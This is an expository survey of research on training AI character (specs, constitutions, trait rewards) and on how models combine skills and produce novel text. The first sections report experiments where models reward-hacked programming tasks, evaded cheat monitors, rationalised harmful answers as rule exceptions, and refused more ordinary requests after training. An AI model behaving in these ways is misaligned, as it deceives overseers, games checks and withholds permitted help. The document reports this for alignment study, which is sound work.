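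Baines and colleagues tested the released models and largely confirmed the low rates, but found that contradictory examples weakened the effect. When 2% of the demonstrations opposed the spec, misconduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not trained on the documents. At 20%, misconduct reached 67%, about the rate before any of this training, though at every proportion tested the model still behaved better than one trained on demonstrations alone. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only at 80%. The documents therefore gave real protection, unlike in the shipping experiment, but it was limited.

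The original study did not check whether the training harmed other abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that the training lowered Qwen3's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They blame the demonstrations, which differed from Qwen3's own way of writing because Claude had written them. Mixing in Qwen3's own answers to ordinary requests restored most of the lost ability and kept misconduct low. Adding those answers only after the character training also restored ability but eroded the good behaviour.

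### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI's main published method uses rewards instead of documents. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) defines fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that test each trait in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply. In one, a user wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good reply finds a safer workaround or limits the update to a few idle robots.

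Any extra training might improve a model, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. They trained the baseline only on OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations. Any consistent difference between the models should therefore come from the replacement.

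The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of its training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on programming tasks, and medical advice, among other things.

The researchers then restricted the new conversations to health. The model trained on these beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the researchers instead left out health and science, performance on health evaluations still improved. Good behaviour can therefore spread between subjects, much as harmful advice does.

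Another control kept all the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The reward mattered more than the topics, at least for the full mixture. The health-only model had no such control, so some of its gains might come from practice with health conversations in general.

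Some of the improvement reflects greater caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But on the questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user conversations, so the whole effect can't come from models behaving differently when they detect a test.

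It is harder to tell how new these situations were. A model rewarded for telling the truth about medicine has been trained in something close to what a deception test measures, even if the test is about code. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie many kinds of good behaviour. The health experiment supports that hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the training would prevent misconduct unrelated to any of the fifteen traits.

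The trained character was also harder to override with harmful prompts or fine-tuning. A prompt asking for bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations by 0.25 and the trained model's by 0.12, while a prompt asking for careful advice helped both about equally. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice also affected the trained model less than a comparison model. However, the comparison model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

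### When later rewards favour misconduct

Developers who train a good character into a model may later undermine it by accident, for example by training the model on a programming task it can pass by cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this on purpose. They first taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution through documents, demonstrations and rewards. Its five rules were to avoid harm, to be honest, never to game an evaluation, to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

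One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and had caught up with the original by step 120. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm showed a similar delay, so the delay did not come from that rule.

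Before 92% of the harmful answers from the models with a constitution, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". These arguments would at least help a person monitoring the model to notice the problem.

Programming tasks gave a similar result. When rewarded for cheating, the character-trained models also learned to cheat on new programming problems. On one set of these problems, automated monitors caught fewer of their cheats than the original model's. But on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original. Character training therefore did little to prevent the cheating that was rewarded, but it somewhat limited its spread to other kinds of task.

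This test used a single, fairly small model, and it was severe because every programming environment allowed cheating. A commercial developer would try to remove such flaws. The result helps to explain the mixed findings on whether a trained character lasts. In Anthropic's study, later training rewarded harmlessness, and the character persisted. Nobody has yet shown that a trained character lasts long when later training directly rewards the opposite behaviour.

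### The same character in four models

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether one description works equally well in different models. They wanted a model to be moderately cautious with money and other resources, because a cautious AI with bad aims might accept a small payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. They defined the right amount of caution by the sure sum that is worth as much to the model as a gamble X:

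CE(X) = −(1/α) · ln E[e^(−αX)], with α = 0.01 per dollar.

An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $38, so the model should prefer a certain $40. A 75% chance of $600 is worth $138, so the model should prefer that gamble to a certain $5.

The researchers gave one copy of each model a prompt describing this character, then trained a second copy, without the description, to match the first copy's token probabilities on open-ended decisions. Both Gemma models learned to behave almost as cautiously as their prompted copies. The two Qwen models learned much less, although they followed the description just as well when it was in the prompt.

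The ranking changed when the researchers altered the format of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for models trained on examples in the original format. For Gemma, training on examples worked at least as well as character training. The Qwen figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of twelve versions of the description. Still, Qwen absorbed the character less readily than Gemma but gained more from it in unfamiliar formats, so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one model will work the same way on another.

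### Rules and reasons

Developers disagree about what a spec should contain. Explicit rules are easier to check, and a long list can cover many cases. Explained values might help a model in cases that no rule addresses, but they leave more room for interpretation. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by writing three specs with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, another explained the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the amount of training was the same for all three.

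Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone. They differed most clearly in how often models twisted their own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

| Spec | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This favours giving reasons over bare rules for one important kind of error. It also shows that bare rules fall short partly because they are too brief, which adding more rules can partly correct.

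Khursheed and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. They compared a constitution of bare rules with one that told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and with a third that derived the other rules from American interests. After training with rewards that opposed the rules, the models cheated, gave harmful answers and explained away their rules about equally often under all three constitutions. But national advantage is a strange reason for honesty, and it gives little guidance about what honesty requires in a difficult case. The experiment is therefore evidence that adding just any reason doesn't help, but weaker evidence that good explanations are useless. It also used only one character-training run per constitution.

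The effect of a stated reason may not depend on its content. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training reply began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5%. When the replies instead began with a statement that the question came from a larger set of problems, the rate was still 62.5%. The researchers have no explanation, but the model may have learned to open all its replies with the added sentence, which then prompted the rest of the trained pattern. A comparison of replies with and without reasons therefore needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length, which the comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* did not include.

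Describing a principle also seems to work better with examples. The charter in the shipping experiment had seven clauses, and in one version the demonstrations covered only five. After training on documents about the whole charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time instead of 19%, and a smaller Gemma model followed them 37% of the time instead of 26%. When Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, the gains shrank. Kutasov and colleagues also found that explaining principles and demonstrating behaviour worked best together.

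The wording of a spec, whatever its form, poorly predicts the side effects of training on it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how each affected the model's adherence to the others. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's internal activations as it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, though the best possible for a method of this type was about 0.89. A developer who adds a value to a spec therefore has to train the model and test it to find out which other values will change.

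## How learned skills combine on new problems, and where they fail to

A helpful answer to a new problem often takes several skills at once, and training can't cover every combination. There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills from a list of 100. Pairing each set of five with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion combinations. The 2.9 million demonstrations in Instella-MoE's training could cover at most about one in 2,600 of them. A model that could only look up stored examples would fail on nearly all the rest.

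### Why larger models should combine more skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that the ability to combine skills follows from how a model's loss falls as the model grows. They draw a diagram that links each passage of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. One of their examples is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". To work out who "they" refers to, a reader needs to know how pronouns work, what "because" means, and something about councils and demonstrations.

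Arora and Goyal's theory assumes that each passage needs k skills drawn at random. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about passages that need that skill. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable because writers could have continued the text in several ways. The rest is excess loss, which roughly halves when the model and its training data both grow tenfold. The theory also assumes that wrong answers to the questions track this excess loss.

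Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of passages, and growing it tenfold cuts this to 5%. If we join the passages at random into pairs, the larger model makes a mistake on at most 10% of the pairs. Each passage needs k skills, so each pair needs 2k, which we can treat as k random pairs of skills. Pairs of passages therefore relate to pairs of skills as single passages relate to single skills, and the error rate is at most what it was before the growth. Any guarantee the theory gives for single skills in the smaller model thus holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold growth extends the guarantee to groups of four skills.

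The mistakes could still all fall on a few skills, but Arora and Goyal use results about random graphs to show that most skills will have an error rate not far above the average. This holds for any set of mistakes of a given size because the lines in the graph are random.

Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion groups of four, far more than any training set could cover. A model that is competent on even a tenth of these groups must handle many that were not in its training data.

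The theory assumes the falling loss and derives its consequences, so it doesn't explain how a network combines skills. It also assumes that skills occur together at random. It measures competence only on text like the training data, which Arora and Goyal point out leaves out generalisation to other kinds of text. The theory concerns understanding a passage, and writing one on request may be harder.

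### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested whether models could combine language skills in a short text. They chose 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, including metaphor, red herring and several kinds of logical argument, and 100 topics that are fairly rare in text, such as sewing and duelling. Each prompt used k skills and one topic, all drawn at random. The model got a definition and an example of each skill and had to illustrate all of them in at most k − 1 sentences. It could then revise its answer.

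One prompt asked GPT-4 to write about duelling using a metaphor, everyday physics, a statistical argument and self-serving bias. Its duellist called the fight a "dance with steel" and victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", then blamed any possible defeat on uneven ground. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a prompt with four skills.

An answer could earn k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 graded every answer three times, and the majority decided each point. Each model wrote three answers to each prompt, and a prompt counts as solved in the table if at least one answer got full marks. The strict version deducts points for naming a skill outright and leaves out 17 skills common in web text.

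| Skills requested | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strict | GPT-3.5, strict | Llama 2 70B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0% | – |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | – | – |

These scores belong to the models of 2023, but the argument that Yu and colleagues built on them still matters. Let p_s be the average frequency of a skill, p_t the average frequency of a topic and L the number of sentences in the training data. If skills occur independently, the expected number of training passages with a given combination is at most

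p_s^k × p_t × L.

GPT-4's training data is secret, so Yu and colleagues estimated these quantities from RedPajama, a public text dataset: p_s ≤ 0.0144, p_t ≤ 0.0022 and L ≤ 50 billion. With four skills, the formula gives 4.7, so the training data could include every combination several times, and success wouldn't show that GPT-4 can handle new combinations. With five skills, it gives 0.07, so at most 7% of the combinations appear in the training data. GPT-4 solved 12%, so even if it had solved every combination in its training data, about two-fifths of its successes would have been new. With six skills, the formula gives 0.001 and GPT-4 solved 8%, so nearly all its successes would have been new.

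The result for five skills would not hold if the training data had 1.8 times as many matching passages as estimated, which could happen if the data was larger than RedPajama or if skills tend to occur together. Yu and colleagues checked only pairs of skills for independence. The result for six skills would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of up to 80, but the sample was small. They drew 100 prompts for each number of skills, and only about a third of those with six would have avoided all 17 common skills, so the 8% probably represents about three solved prompts.

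The grading is also questionable, since GPT-4 marked its own answers. Llama 2, the other grader, gave higher marks to models from its own family, and the researchers noticed a smaller bias of this kind among the GPT models. But people were not obviously better graders. When five researchers marked the same answers, their marks differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

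Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) reports that the work persuaded Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that GPT-4 was much more than a "stochastic parrot". A 2021 paper co-authored by Emily Bender introduced this phrase for systems that stitch together text without regard to meaning.

To pass Skill-Mix, a model must go beyond stored combinations of skills, but the skills it combines don't have to depend on each other. For example, it can write a metaphor followed by an unrelated remark about gravity. Multi-step problems are stricter because later steps need the results of earlier ones.

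### Practice at combining

Models can learn to combine skills separately from learning the skills themselves. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 14,000 short texts that GPT-4 had written for the Skill-Mix benchmark. The training texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the model on combinations of other skills, such as logic and everyday physics, which had appeared only one at a time in its training texts.

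| Training texts | One skill | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4% | 1% |
| One skill each | 87% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 25% | 5% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's score on single skills and raised its score on pairs from 28% to 43%, but hardly affected its score on combinations of three or more. Training on combinations helped the model combine skills it had never combined and, to some extent, combine larger groups of skills.

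Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found something similar for steps that depend on each other. They first used next-token prediction to teach a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, each one separately. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter. Then f turns "abc" into "cba", and g turns that into "ccba". Reinforcement learning on problems with two functions then taught the model to solve new pairs. Although this training included no chains of three functions, the model's success rate on them rose from near zero to about 30%, and it solved about 15% of chains of four.

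Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions alone became excellent at those functions but still could not chain them. A model that had learned to chain string functions could also combine steps in a different task, if it already knew that task's individual steps. The researchers therefore argue that reinforcement learning can teach a new skill, and that pass@k studies missed this because they used tasks the base model already did well on.

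In two other studies, reinforcement learning did little to help models combine skills unless they had first had supervised training on combined examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could solve separate arithmetic problems in a finite field, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved the model only if its earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to about 50%.

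The length of the practice problems may explain much of this disagreement. Suppose a model that has never chained functions gets each step of a chain right 30% of the time. It solves a two-step problem on 9% of attempts and a four-step problem on 0.8%. With eight attempts at each problem, it succeeds at least once on 53% of the short problems but only 6% of the long ones, so reinforcement learning has far fewer correct answers to reward on the long problems. Yuan and colleagues started with two-step problems, while the less successful runs started with three to five steps. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

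Differences between base models could also matter. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which reviews this debate, cites earlier findings that the same training improves models less if they lack habits such as checking their work, backtracking and setting subgoals.

Training on chained problems also helps when the problems are more ordinary. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. After reinforcement learning on such pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

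### Why good parts don't make a good whole

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, directly compared practice on single operations with practice on sequences of them. Their tasks concern data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. A single-step task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might then ask it to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. The list becomes [2, 4, 3] and then [2, 5, 4, 3], and the model has to report only the final list.

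In one experiment, one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model received reinforcement learning on single steps, and another copy received the same amount on composed tasks. Training on single steps often improved performance on those steps but did little for composed tasks. Training on composed tasks greatly improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved performance on single steps. The difference was largest when a computation split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On these tasks, the model trained on single steps was almost perfect at each step, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

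Part of the reason is that mistakes accumulate. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and these errors are independent, it gets through 30 steps without a mistake only 74% of the time. The other part is that a chain takes the model into situations that isolated practice seldom includes. He and colleagues express both in one bound:

chance of failure on the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single steps.

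C measures how often a chain of T steps produces situations that are rare in single-step practice. It is at least T if the model can reach every step without an error, and much larger if practice covers the later situations poorly. A model that usually completes the whole chain must usually get the first step right, so practice on whole chains carries over to single steps more easily than the reverse.

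A small test of tool use showed the same pattern. Training on requests that need one function call transferred poorly to requests that need several, whereas training on requests that need several worked for both. This suggests that training a model to use tools one at a time isn't enough to make it a reliable agent.

### Demonstrations against rewards

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both include composed problems, but they don't seem to teach the same thing. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game in which the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the test prompt stated that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. A navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama from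 2024, received some supervised training at the start of each comparison.

| Test with changed rules | Starting model | More demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The demonstrations always used the old rule, so a model could copy them well without using the sentence that stated it. The rewards were also always based on the old rule, but they did not make the model worse at following the new one. The gain in the card game was small, and the trained model still failed 85% of the time. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed the initial demonstrations, because without them the model did not produce answers in a stable format.

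The paper's title overstates the contrast. Zhao and colleagues trained their model only on demonstrations, and it learned to combine skills that it had never combined in training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that a small model trained on a stronger model's answers can sometimes match or outperform one trained by reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations all followed a single rule, while Skill-Mix texts vary in skills, topic and wording, so variety in the data may matter as much as the training method.

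Still, training with rewards did better in two other controlled comparisons. Yuan and colleagues' model did not learn to compose functions from next-token training on the same data. When He and colleagues trained a model on step-by-step solutions written by a program, it did well on problems of the size it was trained on but much worse on larger ones. The model trained with rewards did better on the larger problems.

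### The shape of a solution

Putting known operations together in a new arrangement is a harder test for a model than repeating a familiar pattern in a longer chain. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested these two abilities separately with the puzzle Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They treated each solution as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the calculations that feed it below. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, using only a reward for correct, properly formatted answers.

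To test new arrangements, researchers removed every puzzle of the form A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with its four-number extensions such as A ÷ (B + C) + D. The base model sometimes wrote expressions of these shapes, but very rarely for puzzles that needed them. After training on other shapes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the removed shapes correctly, starting with the three-number form. Within 32 attempts, the models also solved about 70% of larger puzzles with five numbers and over 40% of those with six.

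Some shapes remained harder than others. With the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 and a target of 24, a solution is

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24.

Park and colleagues call this shape right-heavy because most of the calculation comes after the main operation. A model writing it from left to right has to commit to "8 ÷" before it has worked out the bracket. The table covers four-number solutions in which division is the last operation, and shows how often models' answers of that shape were correct.

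| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three, then one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One, then three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The gap between the last two rows shrinks from 16 points in the smallest model to 3 in the largest. With subtraction as the last operation, the largest model did slightly better on the right-heavy shape. The weakness is clear in small models, but these results don't show that it would persist in large ones.

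Park and colleagues found a hint in formal mathematics that reinforcement learning might change how a model divides up a proof. They studied a 32-billion-parameter model, looking at proofs where one step splits the work into two parts. The second part was the larger in 35% of such proofs in the model's supervised training data, and in 29% of those the model wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. The researchers had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so they could not confirm that this training caused the change.

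### Recombining operations and acquiring a new one

In all these successes, the model used operations it already had. He and colleagues also tested their model on tasks that required something else, such as building a search tree for points in space after practice with trees of single numbers. Other tasks presented a familiar problem as a story about clinic appointments or travel between galaxies, and the model had to work out which formal problem the story described. Composed training had improved performance on longer and differently structured versions of the trained tasks, but it helped only modestly on these new ones.

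*OMEGA* (2025) found a sharper limit in mathematics. Reinforcement learning made models good at separate skills, but they usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. When a problem needed a different strategy from the one in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These mid-2025 results came from a modest amount of training on known strategies. They don't mark a limit of the technology, because AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades.

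Arithmetic gives an exact example of this distinction. Someone who can only add, subtract, multiply and divide can still work out 2³ as 2 × 2 × 2 without having been taught powers. But they can't get √2 from whole numbers with any finite combination of these operations, because the result is always a fraction and √2 isn't one. They need a new operation, or an unending procedure that gets closer and closer to √2.

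Whether a task needs a new operation or only a new combination of known ones depends on what we count as one operation. A model can compare points in space one coordinate at a time, so in principle a model that can sort numbers has all the parts it needs. In practice, it also has to work out how to combine them and carry out more steps without an error. The same task can therefore require a new operation from a model that has practised only large, ready-made steps, but only recombination from one that is reliable at smaller steps. A prompt can also supply the operation by defining an unfamiliar procedure in terms the model knows, so that the model only has to follow the definition.

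### Answering a familiar question instead

A model can also have every skill a request needs but apply the wrong ones because the request resembles a more common request. In a well-known riddle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a small boat. If a user mentions only a farmer and a goat, one trip is enough. Chat models of 2023 and 2024 often still planned several crossings, as the usual riddle requires.

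In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested language models on counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change one of its assumptions. One task was addition in base 9, where 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42 because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. GPT-4 was far better at addition in base 10 than in base 9, though the methods differ only in when to carry. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that changing the numbers alone made the models they tested do worse.

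McCoy and colleagues proposed a general explanation in 2023, which is that a network trained to predict text tends to produce likely text even when the task has a single correct answer. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher in which each letter stands for the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure was the same in both cases.

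Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

P(answer | request) ∝ P(answer) × P(request | answer).

If a network's imperfect decoding favours the correct but unusual word by 20 to 1, but the usual word is 100 times as common in that position, the usual word comes out 5 times as likely. Perfect decoding would rule out the usual word, however common it was. More reliable skills should therefore reduce the bias towards likely text. Written reasoning should too, because it can make the correct answer the likely continuation. In base-9 addition, after a model has written "7 + 5 is one nine and three", the digit 3 is both likely and correct.

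The early scores no longer describe current models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better when McCoy and colleagues tested it in 2024, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. In Farajidizaji and Raina's 2026 tests, the largest Qwen3.5 model was much better than the smallest at following instructions that conflict with a task's usual form, but it sometimes still gave the usual answer.

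Examples in a prompt can create the same problem within a single conversation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, used an asterisk to mean "give the opposites" and a hash sign to mean "swap the words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The prompts included examples of each operation alone and of the two together. More combined examples helped, but more examples of the single operations generally made the models worse at combining them. They often performed only one operation and answered "Poor Proud". Most of the 12 models dated from 2023, and the extra single-operation examples harmed a newer reasoning model's performance less on average, partly because it had already mastered some of the tasks.

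In both this failure and poor transfer from single-step practice, the model has learned the individual skills. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model seems to have treated a combined request as a request for whichever single operation it had more examples of.

### The honey request again

To write the beekeeper's limerick, the model mostly has to combine arithmetic, explanation and verse form, which it probably learned separately in training. Some of these parts depend on each other, as in a chain of functions. The model has to calculate the mean before it can put it in the verse, and it has to compare that figure with the harvests in the explanation. The tone depends less on the other parts and can be added alongside them, like a metaphor in Skill-Mix.

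The rhyme calls for some planning, as a right-heavy expression does. A model that ends the third line with "twenty-four" must then write a fourth line that rhymes with it and is true of the hives. "Is double or more" does both. A model can try several endings if it drafts the poem before answering; otherwise it has to plan ahead or get lucky.

The beekeeper might also ask for a "hive score", defined in the message as the largest harvest minus the smallest, divided by the number of hives. The name is new, but the calculation, (50 − 10) ÷ 3 ≈ 13.3, uses only subtraction and division. If the beekeeper didn't define the term, the model couldn't work out its meaning by combining arithmetic skills and would have to ask.

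A smaller change to the request would test whether the model falls back on a familiar explanation. Suppose the beekeeper writes, "Tell me why the median misleads me." The median is 12 kg, and three hives at 12 kg would give 36 kg, half of the 72 kg harvested. A good limerick would warn that the median doesn't reflect the big hive's harvest. But explanations of skewed data usually criticise the mean and recommend the median, so a model that tends towards likely text might write a neat limerick defending the median instead.

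## What counts as a new output

The honey limerick is almost certainly absent from the model's training data. That is a low bar, because most of the long sentences people write are new too. A claim that a language model has produced something new can rest on any of four standards:

- New string: the exact words do not occur in the training data.
- New meaning: no passage in the training data has the same content, whatever its wording.
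- New idea: nobody had thought of it before.
- Variety: the answer differs from the model's other answers to the same request.

An output can be new by one standard but not by another. A reworded proverb is a new string, but it means the same thing as the original. If a model told every beekeeper the same original joke, the joke would be a new idea, but the model's answers would have no variety.

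### Boden's distinctions

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote the best-known analysis of such questions in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if no one has had it before. A child who notices unaided that 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are both square numbers is psychologically but not historically creative.

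For a language model, the training data takes the place of a person's past experience. New strings and new meanings are therefore rough signs of what Boden calls psychological creativity, while a new idea has to be historically creative. Boden's scheme has no obvious place for variety, probably because a person seldom has the same idea twice, whereas a model may answer the same request thousands of times.

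Boden also described three ways of reaching an idea. Combining joins familiar ideas, as the limerick joins verse and statistics. Exploring finds new possibilities within accepted rules, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transforming changes the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Boden's examples include Arnold Schoenberg's music, which abandoned the home key. The line between exploring and transforming depends on which rules we take as fixed, much as the line between a new operation and a new combination depends on what counts as one operation.

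### Searching for the same words

The simplest measure is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that do not occur in the training data. Suppose the training data were just "The median is twelve. The mean is twenty-four", and a model wrote "The mean is twelve". All three of the output's two-word sequences occur in the training data, so its novelty is zero for n = 2. One of its two three-word sequences, "mean is twelve", does not occur there, so its novelty is 50% for n = 3.

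| n | n-grams in the output | Absent from the training data | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | None | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | None | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | "mean is twelve" | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | "The mean is twelve" | 100% |

The score depends heavily on n. The new sentence is also false for the beekeeper's hives, so a high score doesn't show that a text is good.

Infini-gram, a search tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, can count how often a phrase occurs in trillions of tokens without reading through them all, which would take far too long. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that starts there, so all the occurrences of "the mean is" form one block. To find the start of the block, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the start, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion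 positions, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. A second search finds the end of the block, and the length of the block is the number of occurrences.

The same counts give a finer measure than presence or absence. To estimate how predictable a word is, the program takes the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and calculates how often the word follows it. Suppose the corpus never contains "gave you ten and a" but contains "ten and a" 2,000 times. If "dozen" comes next in 10 of those cases, its probability is 0.5%. For a whole expression, the program combines the probabilities into a perplexity, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), which is higher for rarer wording. Three words with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 0.5% have a perplexity of about 16, as if each were a choice among 16 equally likely words.

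Early studies of this kind disagreed about whether models copy more than people do. RAVEN, a set of tests that McCoy and colleagues introduced in 2021, compared the output of GPT-2 and smaller models with human text that was not in their training data. The models' short n-grams were less novel than those in the human text, but their longer ones were at least as novel. Even so, GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues found roughly the reverse in a later family of models, whose text was less novel than human text for n-grams longer than four tokens.

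The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures how much of a text could not be assembled from phrases already on the web. It calculates the share of words outside any matching phrase of at least L words, then adds up these shares over a range of values of L. Professional writers scored about 66% higher than language models on average, and training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by about 30%.

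The name "Creativity Index" implies that rare wording is a good guide to creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) by asking 26 professional writers to read passages closely. Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and two OLMo models with public training data wrote the rest from summaries of the same stories. A selected expression counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense alone, fitted its context and was original.

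Rare wording did predict creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. Creative expressions were rare at every level of novelty, and the writers found only about 7% of all the selected expressions original. So although 91% of the judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions were negative, this counts less against the measure than it seems to. It may be more telling that a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a reader admired for its portrait of emotional distance.

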